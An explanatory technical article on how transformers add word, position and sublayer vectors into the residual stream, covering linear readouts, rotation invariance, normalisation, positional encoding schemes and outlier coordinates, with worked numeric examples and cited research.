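# Adding vectors that carry different kinds of information in the transformer residual stream

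## What a transformer adds together and why the sum looks wrong

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. The network keeps one vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length is the same in every layer. That length ranges from hundreds of numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

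Halfway through a model, the vector for the word "apple" may carry the word's identity, its position in the sentence, its part of speech, the mood of the passage and a partial prediction of the next word. The transformer adds all of this into the same list of numbers, and the architecture does not reserve some of them for grammar and others for mood. It is reasonable to ask how a sum of such different things can mean anything.

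### The residual update

In many models the vector is a sum from the very start. A table called the embedding holds one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary, and a second vector stands for the position in the text. In the definition that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give for transformers in general, the first state of a token is its word embedding plus its position embedding. (Some newer designs bring position in elsewhere, inside attention.)

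Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, using several units called heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, using dot products between two projections of their vectors (the "query" and the "key"). It then takes the weighted average of a third projection, the "value", and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The feed-forward, or MLP, sublayer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both sublayers produce a vector of the same length as the token's vector, so the model can add the two together.

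Write xₖ₋₁ for the vectors that enter layer k. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out the update in two steps:

yₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = yₖ + MLPₖ(yₖ)

Call the two added vectors aₖ and mₖ. Substituting each line into the next gives the final vector of a model with n layers:

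xₙ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns xₙ into a score for each vocabulary item. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so for each token it adds 192 sublayer outputs to the starting vector. No step overwrites anything, so a sublayer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

Residual connections come from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that deeper networks could train worse than shallower ones, and fixed this by having each block compute a correction that is added to its input. This reduced the error of a 34-layer network from 28.54 to 25.03 per cent. The addition helps because a block with nothing to contribute only has to output zero. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that it also lets part of the training signal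 travel back through the network without passing through any weights.

### The objection

These reasons concern optimisation and don't explain what the sum means. Newcomers tend to notice this. In *Transformer*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's learners' forum, Gregory_Bush asked why the design adds vectors instead of concatenating them (joining them end to end). Suppose coordinate 0 of the word vector represents something like "edible", and coordinate 0 of the position vector changes rapidly from one position to the next, like the lowest bit of a binary counter. After the addition, coordinate 0 holds the sum of the two, so a value of 1.3 could belong to a very edible thing at one position or a barely edible thing at the next. Concatenation would give position its own coordinates and leave the "edible" coordinate unchanged.

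Researchers have published complaints about adding position information, and the same post points out that the problem also arises when a transformer adds a layer's output to its input, which GPT-3 does 192 times. If each sublayer uses coordinate 0 for something different, the final value of that coordinate is a sum of 193 quantities in different units, like a bank balance added to a temperature.

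Another thread on the same forum, *Why is Positional Encoding added to the input*, makes the objection with single numbers. If a + b = 5, nobody can tell whether the parts were 2 and 3 or 2.5 and 2.5. A reply argued that nothing is lost because the original features are still around, but the next sublayer receives only the sum. The objection is correct for single numbers.

### Coordinates and directions

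It stops being correct once the list has two numbers. A coordinate is one entry in the list, while a direction is a fixed pattern across many entries. A model can store a quantity along a direction by adding that pattern, scaled by the quantity. It can then recover the quantity with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, or a dot product with a fixed vector.

Take a stream with just two coordinates. One sublayer writes "noun-ness" of size 3 along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and another writes position 2 along (1, −1)/√2. The total is

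3·(1, 1)/√2 + 2·(1, −1)/√2 = (5, 1)/√2 ≈ (3.54, 0.71).

Neither coordinate means anything by itself, because the first is proportional to noun-ness plus position and the second to noun-ness minus position. This is the muddle that the forum post describes finding in coordinate 0. Yet the dot product of the total with (1, 1)/√2 is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and with (1, −1)/√2 it is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. These dot products recover both quantities exactly because the two directions are perpendicular, so a dot product with one is unaffected by anything that lies along the other.

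Now let a third sublayer write "plural" with size 1 along (1, 0). The total becomes (4.54, 0.71). The reading for noun-ness is now 3.71 and the reading for position 2.71, each too high by 1/√2, about 0.71. Reading along (1, 0) for the plural itself gives 4.54 where the true value is 1. This error is interference: the part of a reading that comes from other features whose directions overlap with the one in question. If feature i has size sᵢ and lies along a direction uᵢ of length 1, then

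reading of i = sᵢ + Σ sⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ), summed over all other features j.

The dot product uᵢ · uⱼ measures how much the directions uᵢ and uⱼ overlap. It is zero when they are perpendicular, but with two coordinates, no more than two directions can be mutually perpendicular.

In the tutorial *Reading and Writing with Projections*, McCormick runs the same exercise with loudspeaker settings. Bass at 0.8 and volume at 0.5, stored along two directions that are slightly off perpendicular, are read back as 0.79 and 0.49. When treble is added at 0.4 and the three directions are spread as far apart as a plane allows, at 120 degrees, the readings are useless: 0.35 for bass, −0.1 for volume and −0.25 for treble. The formula gives the same figures, since each pair of directions overlaps by −0.5 and the bass reading is therefore 0.8 − 0.25 − 0.2. Real models have far more coordinates and seem to store far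 more features than this example suggests they could, through what researchers call superposition.

### Joining end to end and adding

Concatenation looks like the clean alternative, but on inspection it is close to the same operation. Let x be a list of word features and y a list of position features. Join them into one long vector and pass it to a sublayer. The first thing the sublayer does is multiply by a matrix W. Split the columns of W into a block A that meets the word features and a block B that meets the position features. Then

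W applied to (x joined to y) = Ax + By.

So a designer who concatenates the vectors still gets a sum one step later. The same is true of attention, though the standard description makes this hard to see. Textbooks concatenate the outputs of all the heads and multiply by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results.

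In Ax + By the two parts pass through different matrices, while a sublayer that receives the plain sum x + y must apply the same matrix to both. Learning the embeddings removes this difference, because training can store Ax directly in the embedding table, along directions that suit the rest of the model. When a formula fixes the position vectors in advance, only the word embeddings can adapt in this way.

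Both x and y can be recovered exactly from the sum if the stacked matrix W = [A B] has full column rank, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. Multiplying the sum by (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ then returns them. This requires at least as many coordinates in the stream as there are features in x and y together. The forum's a + b is the case W = [1 1], which has two columns but only one row, so it does not meet the condition. Noun-ness and position in two coordinates give a square matrix of rank 2, so both can be recovered. Adding the plural gives three columns of length two, so no choice of readers can return all three values for every input, and some interference is unavoidable.

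Perpendicular directions are convenient, but full rank does not require them. If two features' directions are at an angle θ, each feature can still be read exactly with a vector perpendicular to the other's direction. However, this vector has length 1/sin θ, which is nearly 6 at 10 degrees, and it magnifies noise, or a third feature that happens to lie along it, by the same factor. Crowding therefore makes readings more sensitive to interference well before it makes recovery impossible.

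Full column rank is a demanding condition because it covers every possible combination of values, and real inputs are much more limited. Each position in a text holds one token from a finite vocabulary, and it can be possible to recover the parts of a sum when they come from short lists. For example, if one part is a multiple of ten and the other is a single digit, a sum of 47 must be 40 plus 7. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for whole transformers. The set of parameter values at which two different prompts produce the same final vector at the last token has measure zero. Random initialisation lands in that set with probability zero, and a finite number of training steps does not move the model into it. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not cover deliberate rounding of the numbers,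 but the group also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

The theorem thoroughly answers the worry that summing destroys information about the input, but it does little to answer the forum's question. It guarantees that the information is somewhere in the vector, but doesn't show that a sublayer can extract it with one matrix multiplication. For example, getting the tens digit out of 47 takes a rounding step, which no weighted sum can perform. Two prompts may also differ by too small an amount, or in too complicated a way, for the next sublayer to use the difference.

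### No coordinate has a meaning in advance

The embedding table, the output matrices that write to the stream and the input matrices that read from it all start as random numbers, and training adjusts them together to reduce prediction error. The "edible" example therefore wrongly assumes that coordinate 0 already had a meaning for the position vector to disturb. If position swamps a useful word feature, the error rises, and the next adjustments move one of the two or change the matrix that reads them. Gregory_Bush suspected that addition might be a hack to save width, and that it "ends up working because the training process can learn its way around it". That guess is close, although it makes the process sound more like a repair than it is.

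Elhage and colleagues have a sharper argument, which shows that the design gives single coordinates no special status. Suppose we rotate the stream of a trained model by a matrix R, which preserves all lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity. We replace every embedding vector e by Re, every writing matrix W_out by R·W_out, and every reading matrix W_in by W_in·Rᵀ. The first sublayer now receives Rx₀ and computes W_in·Rᵀ·R·x₀, which equals W_in·x₀. The rotation cancels before any nonlinear function is applied, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit, so it does not matter that such functions would not commute with a rotation. The sublayer's output is then multiplied by R when it is written back into the stream, which becomes R(x₀ + a₁). The same happens at every later sublayer, until a final Rᵀ at the unembedding removes the rotation.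 The model's predictions are all unchanged, even though every coordinate of the stream is now a blend of all the old ones.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its axes are one choice among infinitely many. In the two-coordinate example, the sum that seemed to mix noun-ness and position is the same vector as their concatenation, written in a different coordinate system. Rotating the plane clockwise by 45 degrees turns the total (5, 1)/√2 into (3, −2), where the first coordinate holds only noun-ness and the second holds only position, with its sign flipped.

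But a rotation preserves angles, and therefore every overlap uᵢ · uⱼ. If "edible" and the position signal lie along the same direction in one version of the model, they do so in every rotated version. The objection therefore applies only to features whose directions overlap, and we can find out which features those are in a given model only by measuring them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a language model with 200 million parameters. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the loss changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. They also trained a model in which each read and each write went through its own fixed random rotation, so that no two sublayers shared a coordinate system, and it learned as well as the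 ordinary one. A transformer evidently does not need meaningful coordinates. Ordinary training still produces a few unusual coordinates, and the paper investigates why.

### What normalisation changes

So far the account has left out a step. Before a sublayer of a current model reads the stream, it rescales its copy of the vector to a standard size. There are two common recipes:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b

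RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / (root mean square of x)

The mean, standard deviation and root mean square are computed over the coordinates of one vector. ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, g is a list of learned gains, and b is a learned offset. Only the copy changes, so the stream itself remains the plain sum above.

The division doesn't affect the rotation argument, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Two other steps do depend on the choice of axes. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and the gains scale each coordinate by its own factor. Both are fixed linear operations, so in *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) moved the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices that write to the stream and the gains into those that read from it. They proved that any rotation of the stream then leaves the output unchanged.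 They rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with particular coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its score on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

If the gains stay where they are, far fewer changes of coordinates leave the model's function unchanged. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that in a model with RMSNorm, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. With LayerNorm, one can reorder them but must flip either all the signs or none. Coordinate 17 of one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. When Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, their output scores moved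 by at most about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not allow, moved them by more than 100. The axes of a model as stored are therefore somewhat special, but only because of a bookkeeping choice about where to keep the gains, and a coordinate's number still has no meaning.

The division makes every reading depend on the size of everything else in the vector, an effect that the algebra of readouts leaves out. In the two-coordinate example, the root mean square of (5, 1)/√2 is 2.55, so RMSNorm without gains reduces the noun-ness reading from 3 to 1.18. Doubling the position value from 2 to 4 raises the root mean square to 3.54 and lowers the noun-ness reading to 0.85, although noun-ness has not changed and the two directions are still perpendicular. The division preserves the ratios between features but not their absolute sizes. In a vector with thousands of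 coordinates and hundreds of contributions, one ordinary feature will usually change the total length very little, but a very large one can shrink the readings of all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) removed the normalisation from every model in the GPT-2 family with only a small rise in loss, 0.03 for the largest, so models of that generation seem mostly able to do without it, and therefore without this coupling, once training is over.

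### What addition does not guarantee

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, argues that the effects of the stream's parts need not add up even though the stream is a sum. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 will not simply be its old value plus v, because each sublayer in between computes a nonlinear function of its input and now produces a different output. The unrolled formula still holds, but its terms have changed. The note adds that the states of a network without residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest output and 0 on the rest, so additivity in this sense is not special to residual networks.

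The criticism seems right about prediction across layers, but it doesn't refute the two-coordinate example. A dot product at a given layer recovers the component along a direction at that layer, regardless of what later sublayers do. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee that a trained model has placed its features along separate directions, or that its sublayers read them from those directions.

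Experiments on particular kinds of information have to show whether a linear readout, or something more elaborate, can separate the parts of the sum in a real model, and how much interference sharing the stream causes or how many coordinates it uses up. They also have to show whether the model uses the parts separately, since a researcher may well recover a feature that no later sublayer reads.

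## Adding a position vector to a word vector

Transformers need position information because attention by itself ignores word order. Neither the weights a head computes nor the average it takes depends on the tokens' positions. Without position information, an encoder, which lets every token attend to every other, would give "dog" the same final vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

The original transformer of 2017 dealt with this by adding a fixed vector to each word embedding. Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021), in *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, give the formula. In a model with d coordinates, the vector p for position t has

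coordinate 2i = sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

coordinate 2i + 1 = cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) compares each pair of coordinates to the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round once every 6.28 tokens and the slowest about once every 62,800. Moving k tokens along the text turns each hand by a fixed angle, so the same rotation matrix takes the vector for position t to the vector for position t + k for any t. That should make it easy for an attention head to learn to look a fixed number of tokens back. BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, and later GPT-2 replaced the formula with a learned table of one vector per position. Both the formula and the table are absolute encodings, because they give each position its own vector.

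### The attention score in four terms

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, object that the two vectors are "heterogeneous". A word embedding encodes meaning, to the point that arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies, while a position vector encodes an index. Their case rests on what the first attention layer does with the sum. Write w for a word vector and p for a position vector. The score that decides how much token i attends to token j is

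score(i, j) = W_Q(wᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(wⱼ + pⱼ) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the query and the key. Multiplying out gives four terms, each divided by √d:

- word–word: W_Q wᵢ · W_K wⱼ
- word–position: W_Q wᵢ · W_K pⱼ
- position–word: W_Q pᵢ · W_K wⱼ
- position–position: W_Q pᵢ · W_K pⱼ

The word–word term can make a verb attend to its subject, and the position–position term can make every token attend to its neighbour. Ke and colleagues object that both terms use the same two matrices, because they see no reason to think that a projection suited to meanings also suits positions. They also see no use for the mixed terms, such as the word–position term, which scores how much "apple" should attend to position 7 regardless of which word is there. When they plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT, the mixed ones looked uniform, and they concluded that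 these add noise.

If word and position vectors occupy perpendicular subspaces, W_Q can transform them independently, so the complaint about shared matrices is weaker than it looks. But both kinds of information still have to fit into each head's query, which has only 64 numbers in BERT-Base.

A mixed term is harmless if it is uniform. Attention turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, so a constant added to all of a token's scores cancels out. Mixed terms could do damage only if they were uneven, and the plot does not show unevenness. The plot might equally mean that training had already fixed the problem.

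### How much of the gain comes from not adding

The remedy that Ke and colleagues propose, TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding), keeps position vectors out of the residual stream. Each layer computes a word score from the stream and adds a separate position score with its own matrices U_Q and U_K:

score(i, j) = [W_Q xᵢ · W_K xⱼ + U_Q pᵢ · U_K pⱼ] / √(2d)

This adds about 1 per cent more parameters. TUPE also handles position differently for a special token at the start of the input, whose final vector represents the whole sentence in classification tasks. Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, which would bias this token towards the first few words, so TUPE gives it learned constants in place of position scores. The version with these changes is called TUPE-A, and TUPE-R adds a learned bias for each distance between two tokens.

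On GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tasks, BERT-Base with added positions averaged 82.96, TUPE-A 84.47 and TUPE-R 85.04. TUPE-A had already passed the baseline's final score after 30 per cent of the training steps. The ablations split the gain of TUPE-A into steps:

| Version | Average GLUE | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Position added to the word vector | 82.96 | – |
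| Separate matrices, all four terms kept | 83.64 | 0.68 |
| Separate matrices, mixed terms removed | 83.81 | 0.17 |
| Special token also untied (TUPE-A) | 84.47 | 0.66 |

Nearly half of the gain comes from the handling of the special token, which is unrelated to addition. The version with separate matrices and all four terms still adds word and position information, because its query is W_Q x + U_Q p, the same query that concatenating the two vectors would produce. Removing this addition from the query and key raises the score by 0.17 points, and Ke and colleagues write that removing the mixed terms "does not affect the performance".

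We can't determine from this experiment how much of the remaining 0.68 points comes from using separate matrices, because this version also supplies the position vectors afresh at every layer, while BERT adds them once at the bottom. The gain is therefore not clear evidence for the objection, even though a plain sum does force the matrices to be shared. Well over half of the improvement across the nine scores also comes from one task, CoLA, a small dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, on which TUPE-A gained 7.9 points. I would not be surprised if a second round of pre-training reversed the 0.17-point difference.

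### Tests on several languages and on images

Ravishankar and Søgaard tested the untied encoding on multilingual models. They trained small BERT-style encoders, with 64 coordinates and one head per layer, on English and an artificial second language. The second language was English with different token numbers and its words rearranged to match the typical word order of Arabic, Finnish, Hindi or one of four other languages. The multilingual score measured how accurately the model's vectors matched sentences and words across the two languages.

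On Wikipedia text, TUPE predicted masked words better than the added encodings did, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 61.4, compared with 66.4 for a learned table. Its multilingual score was far worse, at 48.1, compared with 68.6 for the learned table and 69.0 for the 2017 formula. Full-size models trained on English, German and Hindi showed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on an English inference task, TUPE did best in English but transferred less well to German and, by a smaller margin, to Hindi.

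Ravishankar and Søgaard attribute this to the rotation property of the 2017 formula. Under bilingual training the learned table, unlike TUPE's position vectors, drifted towards sine-like waves, so that one linear map could again shift any position by k. The mixed terms also changed from looking uniform to showing bands, and removing either of them affected both the perplexity and the multilingual score. Even if the proposed explanation is wrong, the terms that seemed to be noise in an English model apparently had some use in a bilingual one.

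Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so they need position vectors too. Zhou, Ren and Zhou, writing in *Neural Processing Letters* in 2024, object more bluntly to adding these vectors, calling the addition "not meaningful" because content and position are different physical quantities. They report that concatenation picks up more spatial information, such as horizontal and vertical position and angle, and improves existing models by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent without extra computation.

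Concatenation's advantage over addition is too small to show that the sum is meaningless. Across 13 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, concatenation was ahead in eight, level in three and 0.1 points behind in two, an average gain of about 0.16 points on accuracies of roughly 80 per cent. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error on one accuracy is about 0.18 points, although comparing two models on the same images reduces it. If the sum were meaningless, models that add the vectors should fail at tasks where position matters, but they do almost as well as those that concatenate them.

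Adding a position vector to a word vector also differs from adding metres to kilograms. The sum of metres and kilograms is meaningless because it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In a transformer, training sets the scale and direction of the vectors, and later layers can read the parts separately. The results of Zhou and colleagues fit the more modest conclusion that concatenation is sometimes a slightly easier starting point for training.

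### Where trained models put position

If later layers do read the parts separately, position and content should lie along different directions in a trained model. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured this at every layer. They ran thousands of texts through a model and wrote the vector h for text c at position t as

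h = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The position part pos(t) is the average vector at position t across all texts, minus μ, and the context part ctx(c) is the average vector in text c across all positions, minus μ. The remainder holds everything else, including much of what is specific to each token. Because any table of vectors can be split this way, the findings are the sizes of the parts and the angles between them, not the split itself.

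In GPT-2, whose smallest version has 768 coordinates, the position part occupied about 11 directions and traced a smooth spiral. Its relative size was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between position and context directions, measured as a cosine, averaged 0.05, and the figure for BERT was nearly the same. Random directions would give about 0.1, so position and context directions are closer to perpendicular in these models than they would be by chance. At an overlap of 0.05, a context component of size 10 shifts a reading along a position direction by 0.5.

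GPT-2 must rebuild its position signal early on, so this pattern is more than what remains of the input vector. The vectors leaving the first layer are nearly perpendicular to those entering it, and vector length grows more than a hundredfold across the layers.

Song and Zhong also examined the query and key matrices that Ke and colleagues had criticized. In many GPT-2 heads, the product of these matrices splits approximately into a part that acts on about 20 position directions and a diagonal part that compares the rest of the content, so one shared matrix handles position and content separately. The four-term expansion also helps distinguish types of heads. The position–position term dominates in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content term dominates in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token.

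Lu and Guo began sceptical of the addition, which they compare to "adding apples and oranges", but reached a similar view. They tested it on a small Portuguese–English translation model with 128 coordinates. Multiplying the word vector by a weight w before adding the position vector worked best at w = 0.3, and combining the two with a learned linear layer worked better still. They take this as evidence that a plain sum is suboptimal, which seems fair. But a model can learn word embeddings that already include any factor w, so the result for w concerns how easily training finds a good scale.

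They then averaged the encoder's output over 1,000 random sentences at each position, which cancels most of the content. The 2017 formula spreads position over all 128 coordinates, but after the encoder, three principal directions dominated, and the positions traced a helix along them. Lu and Guo share the forum's concern that two different word–position pairs might add up to the same vector, but they consider this unlikely in 128 coordinates with jointly trained embeddings. They also see an advantage in adding the vectors instead of concatenating them, because the model can learn during training how many coordinates to use for position, which a designer would otherwise have to decide in advance.

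In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) reserved 48 coordinates for position in an encoder. Two directions held 94 per cent of the variance in the learned position table, so three would have been a good guess for the number needed. In an otherwise similar encoder that added position vectors to word vectors, the top two directions held only 23 per cent.

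The same group tested how well a linear readout could recover a token's position. In the encoder that adds position vectors to word vectors, the readout explained 99 per cent of the variance in the first two layers, 82 per cent in the fifth, and only a quarter to a third in the sixth and last. A variant that reserved coordinates for position also lost much of its position signal in the last layer when the output matrix read those coordinates too. Having to predict a word seems to weaken the position signal, whether position is added to the word vector or stored separately.

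### Rotary encoding

Most recent models no longer add a position vector at all. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, describe rotary position encoding, or RoPE, as the dominant choice in open-source language models. It leaves the stream alone and acts inside each head, after the query and key matrices. RoPE groups the numbers of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

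R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

The dot product depends on the two positions only through their difference. Suppose a pair of coordinates turns by 30 degrees per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. At positions 5 and 3 they have turned by 150 and 90 degrees, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the angle between them is again 60 degrees, so the dot product is the same.

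The relation between two words usually depends on how far apart they are and hardly at all on whether they come 50 or 5,000 tokens into a text. Rotary encoding builds this in, while a model that adds position vectors from a table has to learn it. Engineers can also extend a rotary model to longer texts by adjusting the rotation speeds, whereas a learned table has no entry beyond its last position.

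Ke and colleagues gave a different reason from these. They wanted to separate word and position in the attention score, whereas rotary encoding ties the two closely together by rotating the content itself according to position. The move away from added vectors is therefore poor evidence that adding different kinds of information was the mistake.

### Position without a position vector

A rotary model receives no position vector, and its heads average values that are not rotated. As one might expect, the residual streams of rotary encoders hold little information about absolute position. In one rotary encoder, the readouts of Lequeu and colleagues explained between 6 and 32 per cent of the variance in absolute position, depending on the layer. They explained up to 73 per cent of the variance in position within a sentence, presumably because it can be inferred from the words themselves.

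In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore averages i + 1 tokens at position i, counting from zero. The first token contributes 1/(i + 1) of the result, which is a half at position 1 and a tenth at position 9. If every text begins with the same marker, the head adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled according to absolute position. Later layers can use this as a position encoding, although no one designed it as one.

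Song and Zhong found such a signal in Llama 2, a rotary model. The position part took up about 9 directions, but its relative size was only 0.14, compared with 0.84 in GPT-2. Its overlap with context was 0.19, higher than for random directions, so position and context are not as neatly separated in this model, which never received a position vector, as they are in GPT-2 and BERT.

Ruscio and colleagues looked for traces of absolute position in the attention scores of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. After they accounted for every effect of distance, absolute position explained a further 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the variance on average, but 25 to 31 per cent for the first five tokens. They then removed the causal mask so that tokens could attend in both directions, which eliminates the effect of averaging over a growing number of tokens. Between 9 and 35 per cent of the trace remained.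 They attribute this part to the residual stream and the part that disappeared to the mask.

That division probably understates the role of the stream. The scores are computed before the softmax and depend only on two stream vectors and the distance between their positions. Any information about absolute position in the scores must therefore have come through the stream, even if the causal mask in an earlier layer introduced it.

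One identifiable source of the position trace is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with the same marker. In Llama 3.2 3B this vector is about 14 times as long as a typical one. Replacing the marker's embedding removed 40 per cent of the remaining trace at the earliest positions. The rest is spread across directions. In a smaller Llama model, deleting the direction that best predicts position reduced the total trace by only 3 per cent.

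It is harder to establish whether rotary models depend on this signal. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) fed random tokens to three rotary Pythia models and averaged the stream at each position to estimate position directions. From the directions that attention heads share most, he picked the two that carried the most information about position relative to word identity and deleted them at every layer. This removed 86 to 96 per cent of the models' ability to continue a repeated sequence, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect.

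However, the same deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, and guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The Pythia models had lost nearly all their ability to predict text, so their failure to copy is weak evidence about position in particular. The comparison is cleaner in GPT-2, where deleting Wang's chosen pair removed 82 to 92 per cent of copying and raised the loss by 1.3 to 3.4 nats. But deleting the two strongest directions of the position table itself removed only 2 per cent of copying in the medium and large versions and left ordinary prediction almost unchanged.

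## A few coordinates with very large values

Some coordinates in trained models hold unusual values, which we would not expect if every rotation of the stream gave an equally good model. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran thousands of film reviews and Quora questions through BERT and its successor RoBERTa, and collected about 3.6 million vectors from each. The vectors in both models have 768 coordinates. In BERT, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6 per cent of the vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 held the largest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 held the smallest in 88 per cent.

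### Position vectors as the suspected cause

The same coordinates stand out in the position tables. BERT's vector for the first position has its minimum at coordinate 557, while its other position vectors and its word embeddings show no such dip. In RoBERTa, 99.8 per cent of the position vectors from the fourth onwards have their maximum at coordinate 588. Layer normalisation uses the same gains for all tokens, and in BERT's first three layers the gain for coordinate 557 is the largest. Luo and colleagues conclude that normalisation spreads a mark of the first position to every token, and that the residual connections carry it to higher layers.

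They also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch. The one with position embeddings developed an outlier at coordinate 81, not at 588 or 77, so which coordinate it is depends on the random starting weights. The one without position embeddings developed no outliers, but it couldn't distinguish word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other. It may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little.

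A model that generates text is a fairer test because it can infer position from the causal mask, even without position embeddings. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models with and without these embeddings. Perplexity was 26.9 with them and 27.4 without, and the largest value in the stream was 1,104 with them and 1,479 without. Position embeddings therefore can't be the general cause of outliers, though they may well explain where BERT's occur.

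### One coordinate and the cosine

Luo and colleagues connect the outliers to anisotropy. A set of vectors is anisotropic if the vectors lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading over all directions, so that even unrelated words have vectors with a high cosine similarity (their dot product divided by both lengths). One large shared coordinate is enough to cause this. The vectors (1, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 0) are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. If both are given a fourth coordinate of 20, the cosine becomes 400 / (20.15 × 20.12), or 0.99. With 768 coordinates the effect is weaker but still large. If the other values are around 1 in size, a shared value of 28 raises the cosine of two unrelated vectors from 0 to about 0.5.

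In RoBERTa, the average cosine between the vectors of random words was above 0.5 in every layer after the first. When Luo and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero after the models had computed the vectors, both BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors became close to isotropic, so much of the apparent crowding came from using cosine as the measure. Cosines also agreed better with human judgements. On one standard set of sentence pairs, BERT's correlation with the human scores rose from 58.6 to 63.1.

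### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in the 200-million-parameter language model that they had used to test rotation. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates went above 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which compares the fourth powers of a vector's values with their squares:

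kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one vector and x̄ is their mean. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like draws from a normal distribution, and so do those of a sum of many such directions. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so vectors in a stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. Adding one value of 20 to a thousand standard normal draws would raise it to about 83. The model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation the same vectors had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

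Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, so Elhage and colleagues removed the two steps that depend on the axes. Their version does not subtract the mean and uses the same gain for every coordinate. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding was another possible explanation for the large values. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one, and a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If so, forcing the model to work in rotated axes should make it perform worse, but it did not.

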